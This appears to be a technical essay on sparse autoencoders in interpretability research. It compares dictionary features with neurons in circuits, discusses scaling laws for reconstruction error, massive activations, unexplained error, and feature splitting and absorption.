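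In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) asked people to rate the interpretability of units from the 70-million-parameter Pythia model from 0 to 100. Randomly chosen features averaged 52.8 and randomly chosen neurons 32.6. The gap was wider among units important for subject–verb agreement, where features averaged 62.3 and neurons 30.2. The raters were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, recruited from a Slack channel, so other people might find both kinds of unit harder to interpret. The "neurons" also included coordinates without a privileged basis, so the gap probably overstates the advantage of features over hidden-layer neurons.

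The same study tested whether readable labels are useful. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using only male professors and female nurses, so that gender predicted the answer as well as profession did. They read through the 67 features that the classifier relied on and removed the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. They planned to do the same with neurons, but essentially none were interpretable. Instead, they used labels from a balanced set of biographies to choose 55 neurons to remove, which gave the neurons an unfair advantage over the features chosen by reading. They also chose 55 features with these labels. The table gives accuracy on balanced data, in per cent. "Gender" is how well the classifier's output predicts gender, so the ideal value is about 50.

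| Units removed | Profession | Gender | Profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features, chosen by reading them | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| 55 features, chosen with balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons, chosen with balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |

A person reading labels did at least as well as a selection that used the correct answers, which is good evidence that the labels captured something the classifier relied on. The result for neurons is harder to interpret, because if each neuron carries only a small part of the gender information, removing 55 of them will have less effect than removing 55 features.

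### How many units it takes to explain a behaviour

A circuit is a small set of units that accounts for a behaviour. An explanation that needed thousands of neurons would be of little use even if each had a clear label, so the size of a circuit matters separately from how clearly its units are labelled.

Cunningham and colleagues gave a 410-million-parameter Pythia model sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which it should continue with "Bob". They also ran the model on a version with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", then copied feature strengths from the second run into the first, a few at a time. Copying dictionary features brought the model's predictions close to those for the "Vanessa" sentence with fewer changes than copying principal components did. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage. The experiment didn't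 compare dictionary features with neurons, so it supports sparse features only against other learned directions.

Marks and colleagues compared dictionary features with neurons on subject–verb agreement. They trained dictionaries on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer, giving each dictionary 64 times as many features as the activation has dimensions. They gave the model pairs of sentence openings, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and measured how much it preferred one verb form to the other.

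Marks and colleagues estimate how much each feature matters by multiplying the change in its strength between the paired sentences by the slope of the score with respect to that strength. Measuring each effect directly, by replacing the feature's strength with its value on the paired sentence and rerunning the model, would be very slow with so many features. Because the slope may vary between the two values, they average it at ten points between them, a technique called integrated gradients. For example, if the score were the square of a strength that rises from 0 to 1, the true change would be 1. The slope at the end point would give an estimate of 2, while the ten-point average would give 0.9.

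The units with the largest estimated effects form the circuit *C*. To test it, the researchers fix everything outside the circuit at its average value and calculate

faithfulness = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅))

where *m*(*C*) is the score with only the circuit working normally, *m*(*M*) is the score of the whole model, and *m*(∅) is the score with every unit fixed at its average. If these scores were 1.6, 3.0 and 0.2, the faithfulness would be 0.5, and the circuit would account for half of the model's performance.

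Fewer than 100 nodes of the feature circuit accounted for most of the performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. Ablating a few nodes from the feature circuit was enough to eliminate the model's ability to do the task. With neurons, this took hundreds. (A node is a unit at one token position, so a feature that matters at two positions counts twice.)

These figures overstate the dictionary's advantage in two ways. First, the dictionaries missed 1–15% of the variance in the activations, and Marks and colleagues kept the missing part in the model by treating each error vector as a separate node. An error vector in this model has 512 coordinates, so one error node can carry far more information than one neuron, and the researchers acknowledge that the two can't be fairly compared. Removing the residual-stream error nodes severely disrupted the model and limited how faithful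 any circuit could be, while removing those for attention and MLP outputs did less damage. Second, the neurons they counted were coordinates of the same outputs on which they trained the dictionaries, and a single hidden neuron's contribution can be spread over every coordinate of those outputs.

### Circuits made of hidden-layer neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from the AI research organisation Transluce and Stanford University, corrected the choice of neurons by using the units of the MLP's hidden layer rather than its output coordinates. The study applied the agreement test to Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, using existing dictionaries with eight times as many features as dimensions. With integrated gradients, circuits of hidden-layer neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates, but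 still somewhat larger than circuits of dictionary features.

RelP, a better method for estimating each neuron's effect, closed the remaining gap. It simplifies the network for one input at a time by freezing the attention weights, the scaling factors and part of the activation function at the values they take on that input. The simplified network is linear, except that each hidden neuron in Llama is the product of two numbers that both depend on the block's input. Multiplying the input by the slope would count such a product twice (for *x*², it gives 2*x*²), so RelP halves the slope there. The estimated contributions then add up correctly from layer to layer, and RelP computes the slopes only once instead of ten times. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed almost all of the model's performance. The researchers ran these tests on the original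 network, so the simplification affects only which neurons they select.

The results were similar when the selection used single sentences instead of pairs. In the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models, neurons did almost as well as dictionary features, and a wider dictionary made little difference in the smaller model. The dictionary circuits could again include error nodes, which neuron circuits don't have.

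The counts of 1,500 and 200 neurons can't be compared directly, because the two studies used different models and counted different units. Llama is much larger and has a different kind of MLP block. A circuit made only of MLP neurons also leaves the attention blocks running as usual, so it doesn't explain how the model carries the subject's number across a relative clause to the verb. The useful comparisons are within Llama, where neurons matched dictionary features on the same sentences. These results undermine the general claim that features give smaller circuits, but they cover only one grammatical task and a few models.

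If neurons can match features at this, they have practical advantages. They require no extra training, and together they make up the hidden activation with no reconstruction error. Neuron 4140 of layer 17 is also the same unit for everyone who studies a given model, whereas two dictionaries for that model can divide its activations differently. Analysts may still disagree about which neurons matter, as the gap between integrated gradients and RelP shows. Neurons are also convenient for studying training because they keep their position from one checkpoint to the next, even if their meanings shift, while dictionaries require more computation at each stage. Arora and colleagues recommend that new dictionary methods at least report a comparison with hidden-layer neurons, which much recent work on circuits has left out.

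Arora and colleagues' own examples show that labelling remains difficult. In a circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", neuron 4140 of layer 17 has positive activations on plural nouns in several languages, which fits the task. But a neuron in layer 30 has positive activations at the end of English phrases such as "Chen and Sandino" and negative ones on plural verbs and nouns in other languages. Because hidden neurons in Llama can have positive or negative activations, Arora and colleagues give each neuron two labels. They concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and it has even more connections. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, they had to keep about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%.

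They also traced how a chat version of the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The method found 257 important neurons, from which the researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful labels. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for producing the name of a capital. Lindsey and colleagues had found matching groups in 2025 using learned features in a different model. Changing the activations in any of the groups except the one for the general idea of a state changed the model's top prediction as expected. For example, when the researchers suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of another state. The 23 neurons make up 9% of the circuit and were chosen for their labels, so this result shows that some neurons are readable but provides little evidence about the other 234.

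### What the network computes with

A readable label, like a successful probe, doesn't establish that the network uses the unit. Evidence of use comes from ablations and similar interventions.

The best-documented case from Bricken and colleagues is a feature for Arabic script. Such text makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. No single neuron is equivalent to the feature, whose direction has sizeable components along at least 27 neurons. The neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages. When the team ablated the feature in a passage of Arabic, the model assigned less probability to the correct Arabic tokens. When they held features at high values while the model was generating text, the text changed to match the features' labels. The autoencoder was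 not trained on these effects, so they are evidence that the model uses the direction.

Ablating a feature and seeing the output change can rule out that the feature does nothing, but it isn't evidence that the feature's direction is a basic unit of the model's computation. Suppose later layers read two directions, *d*₁ and *d*₂, for separate purposes. Ablating a feature that points halfway between them would also change the output, because it would disturb both. Nor can this test decide between features and neurons as ways of dividing up an activation, because changing a neuron can affect the output too. In the state-capital experiment, Arora and colleagues adjusted a single neuron across 50 questions, and in most of them this was enough to change the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

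The architecture doesn't show which unit is better either. Within an MLP block, the nonlinear step acts on individual neurons, so in a narrow sense the network does compute with them. But the next matrix computes weighted sums of neuron activations, and a concept spread over 27 neurons can affect later layers through one such sum.

Dictionaries also miss some of the information a network uses. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the layer-2 residual stream of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model with its reconstruction, perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the loss rose by about 0.47. Bricken and colleagues' main dictionary preserved 79% of the MLP layer's contribution to lowering the loss, and one with 131,072 features preserved 94.5%. The dictionaries may be incomplete, or part of the computation may not break down into sparse features at all,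 and we can't tell which from the size of the error.

Bricken and colleagues found some support for the stronger claim by training a second transformer on the same data from a different seed. Its dictionary contained an Arabic feature whose activity correlated at 0.91 with that of the first model's Arabic feature, and they take matches like this as a sign that features have some existence beyond a single model. But both models learned from the same text, and any method that finds common patterns in text would probably find Arabic script twice. The team takes no position on whether models are really composed of features or features are just a convenient description after the fact.

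## How do dictionary size, sparsity and reconstruction trade off?

A dictionary reconstructs activations more accurately if it has more features, or if more of them can be active on each token. Both changes make the dictionary harder to use, because people have to label more features in a larger dictionary and consider more features per token in a less sparse one. In the formulas below, *n* is the number of features in the dictionary (earlier it was the length of the activation) and *k* is the number active on a token.

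### Three measurements and what they miss

Besides L0, the average number of features active on a token, researchers report explained variance and added loss. Explained variance compares the dictionary's error with the error from always guessing the average activation *x̄*:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖*x* − *x̂*‖²) / (average of ‖*x* − *x̄*‖²)

The fraction of variance explained is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than the mean activation. Some papers instead report the fraction of variance unexplained, also called the normalised error. To get the added loss, researchers run the language model with the reconstruction *x̂* in place of the activation *x* at one layer and subtract the original loss from the new one.

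Explained variance is hard to interpret without L0, the average number of active features per token, because reconstruction becomes trivial as L0 approaches the number of dimensions. Good values of both still don't guarantee that a dictionary is informative. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature per token, since it would have a direction for every possible activation. We would learn nothing about the network from it, even though its L0 and explained variance would both be 1 and it would add no loss.

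Explained variance also doesn't determine added loss. Suppose an activation has two coordinates with variances of 99 and 1, and the dictionary reconstructs the first exactly but captures none of the variation in the second. The explained variance is 99%. If later layers use only the second coordinate to choose between "is" and "are", the reconstruction has lost all the information used for that choice. In practice, both measurements usually improve together as a dictionary grows, but Gao and colleagues found that, at an L0 of 128, TopK dictionaries had a lower added loss than other kinds with the same squared error.

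Papers often convert added loss into a percentage score by comparing it with the loss added by setting the whole activation to zero. High scores are very easy to get for the residual stream, because zeroing it destroys nearly everything the model has computed so far. If zeroing raised the loss by 8, for example, a dictionary that added 0.14 would score about 98%. Bricken and colleagues' percentages for an MLP layer use the same kind of baseline, but zeroing one MLP layer raises the loss much less, so those percentages aren't comparable with residual-stream scores.

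Gao and colleagues' largest dictionary, which had 16 million features and was trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's residual stream, shows how much the choice of baseline matters. It scored 98.2% against the zeroing baseline, but substituting its reconstructions into GPT-4 raised the loss to that of a language model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The second figure seems more informative to me.

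### The frontier at a fixed size

To measure how sparsity affects reconstruction error, researchers fix the number of features, train several dictionaries with different values of *k* (or of the penalty λ), and plot each dictionary's error against its L0. The error falls as L0 rises. This curve is called the sparsity–reconstruction frontier, and a training method with a lower curve has less error at the same L0. Gao and colleagues found that, with 32,768 features, TopK had a lower curve than the standard ReLU encoder and about the same curve as the gated encoder.

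Comparing single points from different curves of reconstruction against sparsity can mislead. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) trained dictionaries of about 32,000 features on Llama 3.1 8B. The JumpReLU dictionary reached an explained variance of 0.763, compared with 0.681 for TopK, but it had about 100 active features per token and the TopK dictionary had 32. The experiment therefore doesn't show which encoder is better, and the researchers don't claim that it does.

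Researchers can also adjust the tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction after training by changing the rule that decides which features are active. Gao and colleagues found that training a ReLU autoencoder with a weak penalty and then applying a TopK or threshold rule sometimes worked better than training with a penalty strong enough to give the same L0. This fits the earlier evidence that a strong L1 penalty damages the learned directions.

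### The scaling law

Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries of many sizes and sparsities on one layer of GPT-4, five sixths of the way through the network, and fitted a formula to the normalised error:

*L*(*n*, *k*) = *A*(*k*) *n*^(−*α*(*k*)) + *B*(*k*)

The first term is the part of the error that shrinks as the dictionary grows. Its exponent *α*(*k*) sets how fast, and *A*(*k*) sets its overall size. The second term, *B*(*k*), is a floor that extra width does not remove. With the published constants and natural logarithms,

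*A*(*k*) = *e*^(−0.50) *k*^0.26

*α*(*k*) = 0.017 + 0.042 ln *k*

*B*(*k*) = *e*^(−1.32) *k*^(−0.085)

The exponent rises with *k*, so widening the dictionary helps more when more features are active. Making the dictionary 64 times as wide removes 35% of the removable error at *k* = 8 (exponent 0.10), 49% at *k* = 32 (exponent 0.16) and 60% at *k* = 128 (exponent 0.22). Error still falls slowly with width at all three values of *k*. Halving the removable error at *k* = 32, for example, takes a dictionary about 70 times as wide.

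*A*(*k*), the removable error extrapolated to a dictionary with a single feature, also rises with *k*. That extrapolation is far outside the range of the fit. For any dictionary with more than about 500 features, the larger exponent outweighs the larger *A*(*k*), so the removable error falls as *k* rises, as expected when more features are active.

The floor falls by only about 6% each time *k* doubles. The table shows the percentage of variance explained. I calculated these values from the formula using the rounded constants; they are not measurements.

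| Active features, *k* | *n* = 16,384 | *n* = 131,072 | *n* = 1,048,576 | Limit set by the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40 | 47 | 53 | 78 |
| 32 | 49 | 58 | 64 | 80 |
| 128 | 57 | 66 | 72 | 82 |

Each column shows the tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction at one dictionary size. A small dictionary with many active features can reconstruct about as well as a large dictionary with few. For example, 16,384 features with *k* = 128 do about as well as 131,072 features with *k* = 32. The formula holds only while *k* is much smaller than the number of dimensions.

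Gao and colleagues hadn't expected the error to have a floor, but including one made their fit much better. They suggest that activations may contain unstructured noise, which a sparse dictionary can hardly compress. They also found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error at the same *k*, and that error falls more slowly with dictionary size in these models.

*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) offers some independent support for the shape of the law. It trained TopK autoencoders on embeddings (vectors that summarise whole texts) of astronomy and computer science abstracts. At *k* = 16, the error fell with width at exponents of 0.12 and 0.13, close to the 0.13 from Gao's constants. The exponents aren't directly comparable, though, because the fits for embeddings, unlike Gao's, had no error floor. The error also fell faster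 with training compute at *k* = 64 than at *k* = 16.

### What a wider dictionary costs

Identifying which features are active takes more information in a larger dictionary. L0 doesn't reflect this because it counts only the active features, so it can stay at 32 whether the dictionary has sixteen thousand features or sixteen million.

There are 16,384! / (32! × 16,352!) ways to choose 32 features out of 16,384. If all are equally likely, the base-2 logarithm of this count gives the bits needed to name one choice. Since 16,384 is 2¹⁴, naming one feature takes 14 bits, and naming 32 in order takes 448. The order doesn't matter, which saves log₂(32!), or about 118 bits, and leaves about 330. Each doubling of the dictionary adds about 32 bits, one per active feature. After ten doublings, the dictionary has 16.8 million features, and naming the 32 active ones takes about 650 bits.

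At an L0 of 32, the larger dictionary's code is therefore almost twice as long, which is one reason its reconstruction is better. Gao and colleagues likewise warn that comparing errors across dictionary sizes isn't fair, because a wider dictionary has a looser information bottleneck.

Doubling *k* takes more bits than doubling the dictionary size. Choosing 64 features out of 16,384 takes about 600 bits, 270 more than choosing 32, and those 270 bits would be enough for more than eight doublings of the dictionary. Doubling *k* also doubles the number of feature strengths to store, while widening the dictionary adds none. By this count, widening the dictionary reaches a given error with fewer bits than raising *k*. But the calculation ignores the work of training and labelling the extra features. It also overstates the bits needed for real features, because some are much more common than others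 and a good code would use fewer bits for the common ones.

A wider dictionary also needs more training. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed before GPT-4 dictionaries stopped improving grew roughly as *n*^0.65, where *n* is the dictionary size. They didn't separate the effect of training on more activations from that of training for longer on the same ones. The difference matters for storage, because 1.28 billion activations from Llama 3.1 8B take up 9.54 tebibytes.

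Koriagin and colleagues separated the two by fixing the total number of training examples and varying how many of them were distinct. In the most repetitive runs, the autoencoder trained on each stored activation 128 times. They trained 96 BatchTopK dictionaries on layer 15 of the model, all with an average of 32 active features. The next table shows results for the largest budget, 1.28 billion examples. A dictionary has enough distinct activations when its explained variance is within 0.005 of the best for a dictionary of that size. The table gives ranges because they tried only some numbers of distinct activations.

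| Features in the dictionary | Best explained variance | Distinct activations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.653 | 20–40 million |
| 32,000 | 0.681 | 40–80 million |
| 64,000 | 0.703 | 80–160 million |
| 128,000 | 0.720 | 160–320 million |

Doubling the size of a dictionary doubles the number of distinct activations needed to train it, which is at least 1,250 per feature. Beyond that, repeating the stored activations works almost as well as collecting new ones. The smallest dictionary could be trained by reusing a set of 20 million activations 64 times, which cut the storage to about 153 gibibytes. This saving is useful for studying how a network changes during training, since every checkpoint needs its own activations.

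Repeating activations doesn't make up for having too few distinct ones. When trained on 128 million examples, including repeats, the smallest dictionary reached an explained variance of 0.580 with one million distinct activations and 0.639 with 128 million. Part of the reason is probably that smaller sets miss more of the rare concepts. If a concept appears on a fraction *p* of tokens and the tokens are independent, a set of *U* activations misses it with probability (1 − *p*)^*U*. For a concept that appears on one token in 10 million, this probability is about 90% with one million activations, 14% with 20 million and close to zero with 160 million. These figures are rough because real tokens come from connected passages and so aren't independent.

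The law fitted to these runs also has a ceiling, at an explained variance of 0.760. This is equivalent to a floor of 0.24 in Gao's formula, compared with 0.20 for GPT-4 at the same *k*. The two values may be close by coincidence, since the models and layers differ, but both fits imply that at this sparsity, a fifth or more of the variance would be very hard to capture by widening the dictionary.

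These results come from single training runs at one sparsity, with no error bars. The threshold also varies with the text. At 32,000 features and a budget of 640 million examples, 40 million distinct activations were enough for Python code, but mathematical text required 80 million. In the two larger dictionaries tested for absorption (a fault in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one that should also apply), it got worse as the number of distinct activations increased.

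### How the law changes from layer to layer

Gao's law describes one layer of one model. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted the same kind of law to every layer of two Gemma 2 models, using 844 JumpReLU dictionaries from Google's public Gemma Scope collection. The exponent varied considerably across layers. It started high at the input, dropped in the middle layers, peaked about five sixths of the way through and fell again at the end.

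They explain this by the geometry of a layer's activations, which may lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. The surface's intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which one can move along it. Sums of the same few fixed directions form a flat region, so sparse sums fit a curved surface the way flat tiles fit a ball. A surface with a higher intrinsic dimension needs more tiles, and tiles of a given size fit worse where it curves more.

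In Gemma 2 9B, a measure of curvature alone accounted for 93% of the variation in the exponent across layers, and 87% when used to predict layers left out of the fit. Curvature changes with depth, so these results might have reflected an effect of depth. To test this, Zaher and colleagues left out whole blocks of neighbouring layers and predicted their exponents. In both models, curvature and intrinsic dimension together predicted them better than any curve based on depth.

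Most layers had only two dictionary sizes in common, too few to distinguish a slow rate of improvement from a high error floor. Three layers in each model had enough sizes to estimate both. At those three layers in the smaller model, a formula without a floor gave exponents that fell from 0.23 to 0.12, as if width helped only half as much at the last of the three as at the first. With a floor included, the exponents were all between 0.38 and 0.40, but the floor varied and was higher where curvature and intrinsic dimension were higher.

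This also weakens a comparison with GPT-4. Zaher and colleagues note that Gemma's exponents at five sixths depth are within about 0.03 of Gao's value of 0.181 at *k* = 50. But Gao's exponent comes from a formula with a floor, while these Gemma exponents come from one without. The Gemma exponents fitted with a floor are about twice as large, though they are from other layers.

Since curvature and dimension rise and fall together in real models, the study also used 150 artificial surfaces on which they varied independently. For surfaces with at least seven dimensions, intrinsic dimension alone accounted for 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell with width, and curvature for 9%. Dimension accounted for 23% of the variation in the error left at the largest width, and curvature for 51%. The dictionaries reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly.

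I don't think the floor can be an absolute limit. Gao's example of the infinitely wide dictionary shows that enough directions will reconstruct anything, because the tiles can always get smaller. Zaher and colleagues argue in an appendix that some error from curvature would survive even infinite width, but their conclusion makes the more careful claim that width reduces the error only slowly over the sizes anyone can train. The evidence supports this more careful claim. Some of the flattening may also come from training, because the widest Gemma Scope dictionaries got less training relative to their size.

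### When a few huge activations dominate the score

In many language models, a few coordinates take enormous values on a few tokens, often the first in a passage. These massive activations are often nearly the same regardless of the text, and the tokens that carry them attract attention from other tokens. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) studied ten language models and found that massive activations put 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers along a single direction, the first principal component.

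A dictionary reconstructs that one direction almost exactly, which makes its explained variance look excellent. If the direction holds a share *w* of the variance and its own error is negligible, then

unexplained share of everything else ≈ unexplained share of the total / (1 − *w*)

In GPT-2, *w* is 0.97, so the true error on everything else is about 33 times the reported error. Dictionaries for GPT-2 explained 99.6% of the total variance but left about 13% of the variance in everything else unexplained. For Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, the corresponding figures were 99.96% and 33%.

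The huge activations distort training as well as scoring. Suppose the dominant direction is (1, 0) and the activation is (10, 0). One feature pointing along (1, 0) can reconstruct it at strength 10. Two features pointing along (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each at strength 6.25, reconstruct it equally well because their second coordinates cancel. Training a TopK autoencoder doesn't favor either solution as long as there are features to spare, and different seeds give different mixtures. Delisle and Tan call these partly aligned features "tiles".

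Ablating one of the two tiles leaves (5, −3.75). This halves the dominant coordinate and introduces a false value in the other, so it may do a lot of damage even though the tile has no meaning of its own. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the 50 features whose removal hurt the model most had no close match in a dictionary trained from another seed, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Ranking features by the effect of ablating them, as studies of circuits do, could produce a list made mostly of tiles.

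The L1 penalty helps here because it gives the single feature, with a strength of 10, a lower loss than the two tiles, with a total strength of 12.5. When Delisle and Tan added a small L1 penalty to TopK training on GPT-2, the share of the top 50 features that recurred across seeds rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. L0 and the error outside the dominant direction each changed by less than 1%.

Their main remedy, which is simpler, is to subtract the dominant direction from each activation, train the dictionary on what is left, and add the direction back to the reconstruction. This reduced the error on the rest of the activation by 33.9% in Qwen but by less than 5% in the other models they tested. In the affected models, 73–99.5% of the top features then recurred across seeds. The share hardly changed across the whole dictionary, so tiles account for only a small part of the differences between seeds.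 The subtraction also helped in crosscoders trained on Pythia.

How much this matters for a published dictionary depends on how its developers prepared the activations and on the layer. Gao and colleagues scaled every activation to the same length before training. For their GPT-2 dictionary, the ratio of the error outside the dominant direction to the reported error is 1.03 on the scaled activations and 10.9 on the original ones. The ratio is also close to 1 for Gemma Scope and a similar collection for Llama, and about 2 for Gemma Scope 2, a later release. In the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, the dominant direction holds 93–94% of the variance at two earlier layers but 11% at the last layer.

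### What the dictionary leaves out

Dictionaries don't reconstruct activations perfectly. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the error that remains. For each of several dictionaries on two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, they fitted a matrix to predict the error *x* − *x̂* from the activation *x*, then tested it on held-out activations.

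The matrix predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary, although one would expect the error to be close to noise. For example, if a dictionary has no feature for some direction *u* of length 1, the error always contains (*u*·*x*)*u*, which is a linear function of the activation *x*. So the predictable part probably includes whole directions that the dictionary hasn't learned. The researchers checked separately for the shrinkage described earlier, and it doesn't account for all of the predictable part.

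At the middle layers of the Gemma models, the unpredictable part of the error stayed about the same across a wide range of dictionary sizes, as long as L0 was fixed. The total error fell, so the improvement must have come from the predictable part. This is roughly consistent with Gao's floor, although Engels and colleagues think that some of the predictable error would also remain in very large dictionaries.

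To test whether the two parts differ, they trained a new sparse autoencoder on each. The one trained on the unpredictable part reconstructed it less well and found features that were harder to interpret, which suggests that this part contains fewer concepts that a larger dictionary could capture. Both parts still contributed to the added loss in proportion to their size.

Some of the unpredictable error may come from the one-pass encoder, which may choose the wrong features even when the dictionary has the right directions. When Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best feature strengths, this error fell only slightly. It fell more when they predicted part of the activation from a dictionary at an earlier layer, so some of the error may be information that earlier layers had already represented in a form that a dictionary can capture.

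The size of the error is even more predictable. In most of the dictionaries tested, a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates predicted between 70% and 95% of the variance in error size across tokens. Large and small dictionaries also did badly on mostly the same tokens. An average explained variance of 80% therefore doesn't mean that a dictionary captures 80% of every activation, so it makes sense for a researcher interested in one kind of sentence to measure the error on those sentences.

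It is less clear whether the errors are unusually harmful. Wes Gurnee found that they raised the loss more than random changes of the same size did, which would mean that dictionaries tend to lose what the model needs. Engels and colleagues cite two later studies in which the gap disappeared when the random changes pointed along the difference between two real activations. This is probably because the model is sensitive to changes in the directions where its activations normally vary and insensitive to most others.

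### Choosing a size and a sparsity

Gao and colleagues tested GPT-2 dictionaries of many sizes on several tasks. Larger dictionaries were generally better on all of them, but the best number of active features, *k*, depended on the task. Simple explanations based on token patterns fitted best when *k* was small. In a test with 61 labelled datasets, a larger *k* made it easier to find a single feature that matched a known concept. Ablating a feature also affected fewer of the model's predictions when *k* was larger. These last two trends reversed at *k* = 512, which is close to the activation's 768 dimensions.

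This suggests a small *k* and as wide a dictionary as the data and labelling budget allow for someone who wants to browse and label a model's concepts. Someone who wants to detect a known concept could try a moderately larger *k*, and a small set of labelled examples will test that choice better than explained variance. In either case, it is sensible to train a few small dictionaries to see where the frontier flattens before training a large one.

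When the goal is to explain a behaviour, the added loss on text that shows the behaviour matters most. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, recommends that researchers who edit features keep the error term, which avoids part of the reconstruction problem. If an edit changes the feature strengths from *f* to *f*′, the new activation should be *x* + *D*(*f*′ − *f*), not the reconstruction from *f*′. Otherwise, the measured effect includes both the edit and the removal of everything the dictionary missed.

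When comparing checkpoints, a researcher has to decide whether to hold *k* or explained variance fixed, and report the other. If activations become harder to reconstruct during training, dictionaries for later checkpoints will explain less variance at the same *k*, or need a larger *k* to explain the same amount. Dictionary size, the amount of data and the preparation of the activations should be the same for every checkpoint, or a change in the dictionary may be mistaken for a change in the network.

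Good reconstruction doesn't show that *k* is well chosen. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment on synthetic data with 128 known concepts, in which TopK autoencoders recovered 98.4% of the concepts at *k* = 20 but only 23.4% at *k* = 50. A higher *k* makes the data easier to reconstruct, but at *k* = 50 most of the directions used to do so no longer matched the true ones. Language models have no list of true concepts to check against, so researchers could set *k* too high without noticing.

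## What happens to the concepts when the dictionary grows or gets sparser?

The size and sparsity of a dictionary affect how well it reconstructs activations, which concepts get their own feature, and whether that feature is active everywhere the concept is present.

### Splitting

One feature in a small dictionary can become several in a larger one, which is called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of several sizes on the same MLP layer. The one with 512 features had a single feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. The one with 4,096 features had three, which together covered about the same tokens, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

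Of the three base64 features, one was active mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. This distinction helps predict the next token, because the tokeniser merges neighbouring digits, so one digit token rarely follows another. The third feature seemed arbitrary until the team noticed that it responded strongly to "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. Its top examples contained strings that decode to plain text, unlike those of the other two features. A larger dictionary can therefore reveal something real about the model that nobody had set out to find.

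Features of one dictionary can both split and merge in the next, so the splits don't form a tidy tree. The 512-feature dictionary has a feature for "the" in mathematical prose, which makes words like "denominator" and "theorem" more likely. A larger dictionary has a version for machine learning that makes "dataset" and "classifier" more likely. In one of the team's dictionaries, more than a hundred features respond mainly to "the" in different contexts.

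Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would recover an idealised set of "true features", and that smaller dictionaries summarise this set. If so, the exact size of the dictionary would matter little.

### Absorption

Splitting does no harm if the new features together cover the old concept. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) give the example of a "starts with L" concept that splits into one feature for capital L and one for lowercase. They also found a kind of splitting that leaves parts of the old concept uncovered.

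"A is for Absorption" studied first letters because the right answer is known for every word. It gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word to complete in the same way, and trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at that word. It then looked for the feature that best matched each probe. In a layer-3 dictionary with about 16,000 features and an L0 of 59, one feature seemed to detect words starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.81. But the feature was inactive on "short", although the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it.

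A feature for the word "short" was active instead, and it had absorbed the concept "starts with S". Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main feature's. But it activated about five times as strongly on "short" as the main feature did on other words, so it contributed a similar amount along the S direction. Ablating it affected the model's preference for the letter S far more than ablating any other feature did. Once the researchers had removed the S component from its direction, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

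The sparsity penalty rewards this. Let *p* be the direction for "starts with S" and *c* the direction for "short", perpendicular and of length 1. The activation for "short" is *p* + *c*, and the activation for other S words is *p*. Chanin and colleagues consider a family of dictionaries in which δ, between 0 and 1, sets the degree of absorption:

| | Encoder pattern | Direction | Strength on other S words | Strength on "short" |
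|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" feature | *p* − δ*c* | *p* | 1 | 1 − δ |
| "Short" feature | *c* | *c* + δ*p* | 0 | 1 |

The reconstruction of "short" is (1 − δ)*p* + (*c* + δ*p*) = *p* + *c*, which is exact for every δ. The strengths on "short" add up to 2 − δ, so full absorption (δ = 1) halves the penalty on that word without reducing accuracy.

A standard sparse autoencoder requires each direction to have length 1, but *c* + δ*p* is longer. If it is shortened to length 1, the feature's strength must rise to √(1 + δ²) to compensate. The total strength on "short" is then 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which still falls steadily, from 2 with no absorption to 1.41 with full absorption. TopK autoencoders don't penalize this total, but absorption frees one of the *k* active features to represent something else, and Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in TopK dictionaries.

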